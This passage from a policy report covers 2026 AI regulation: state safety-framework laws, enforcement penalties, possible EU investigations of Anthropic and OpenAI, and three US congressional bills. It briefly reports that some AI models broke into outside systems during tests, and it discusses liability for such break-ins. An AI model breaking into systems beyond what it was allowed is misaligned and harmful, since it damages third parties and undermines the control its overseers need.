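The state laws rely more on the market. They require developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks but leave most of the content to them. The public, customers and investors are then supposed to react to what they read. This is still partly a convergence assumption, because it depends on publicity to make companies choose strict rules. Stelling and colleagues found the existing frameworks vague, so readers may have little to react to. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, a first among state laws according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

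California law also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Some now keep two documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, and its older Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. The more ambitious promises therefore tend to be in the document that is harder to enforce.

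The penalties differ greatly in strength. In the earlier example, where inspectors caught half of all violators, the fine had to exceed $1.2 billion to deter the company, so a $1 million fine would make no difference. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum is $1.5 billion, which would be enough if regulators imposed it.

The EU has not yet shown that it will. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption applies to the tests in which the models broke into outside systems. If they are right, the strongest law in force would not cover the year's most serious incidents. Mistral's last place in the safety index is little help in judging whether EU law works, because the institute stopped collecting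 evidence two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

Congress was considering three main proposals in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
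- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

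Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would do the most to address the problems of 2026. Evaluators inside the companies could see models before release, and developers would be liable for break-ins they caused. Anthropic, which has called for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments, had been circulating a weaker bill of its own. Politico published the confidential draft in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and would be rewritten. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in December 2026, most of its measures would not take effect until mid-2028.
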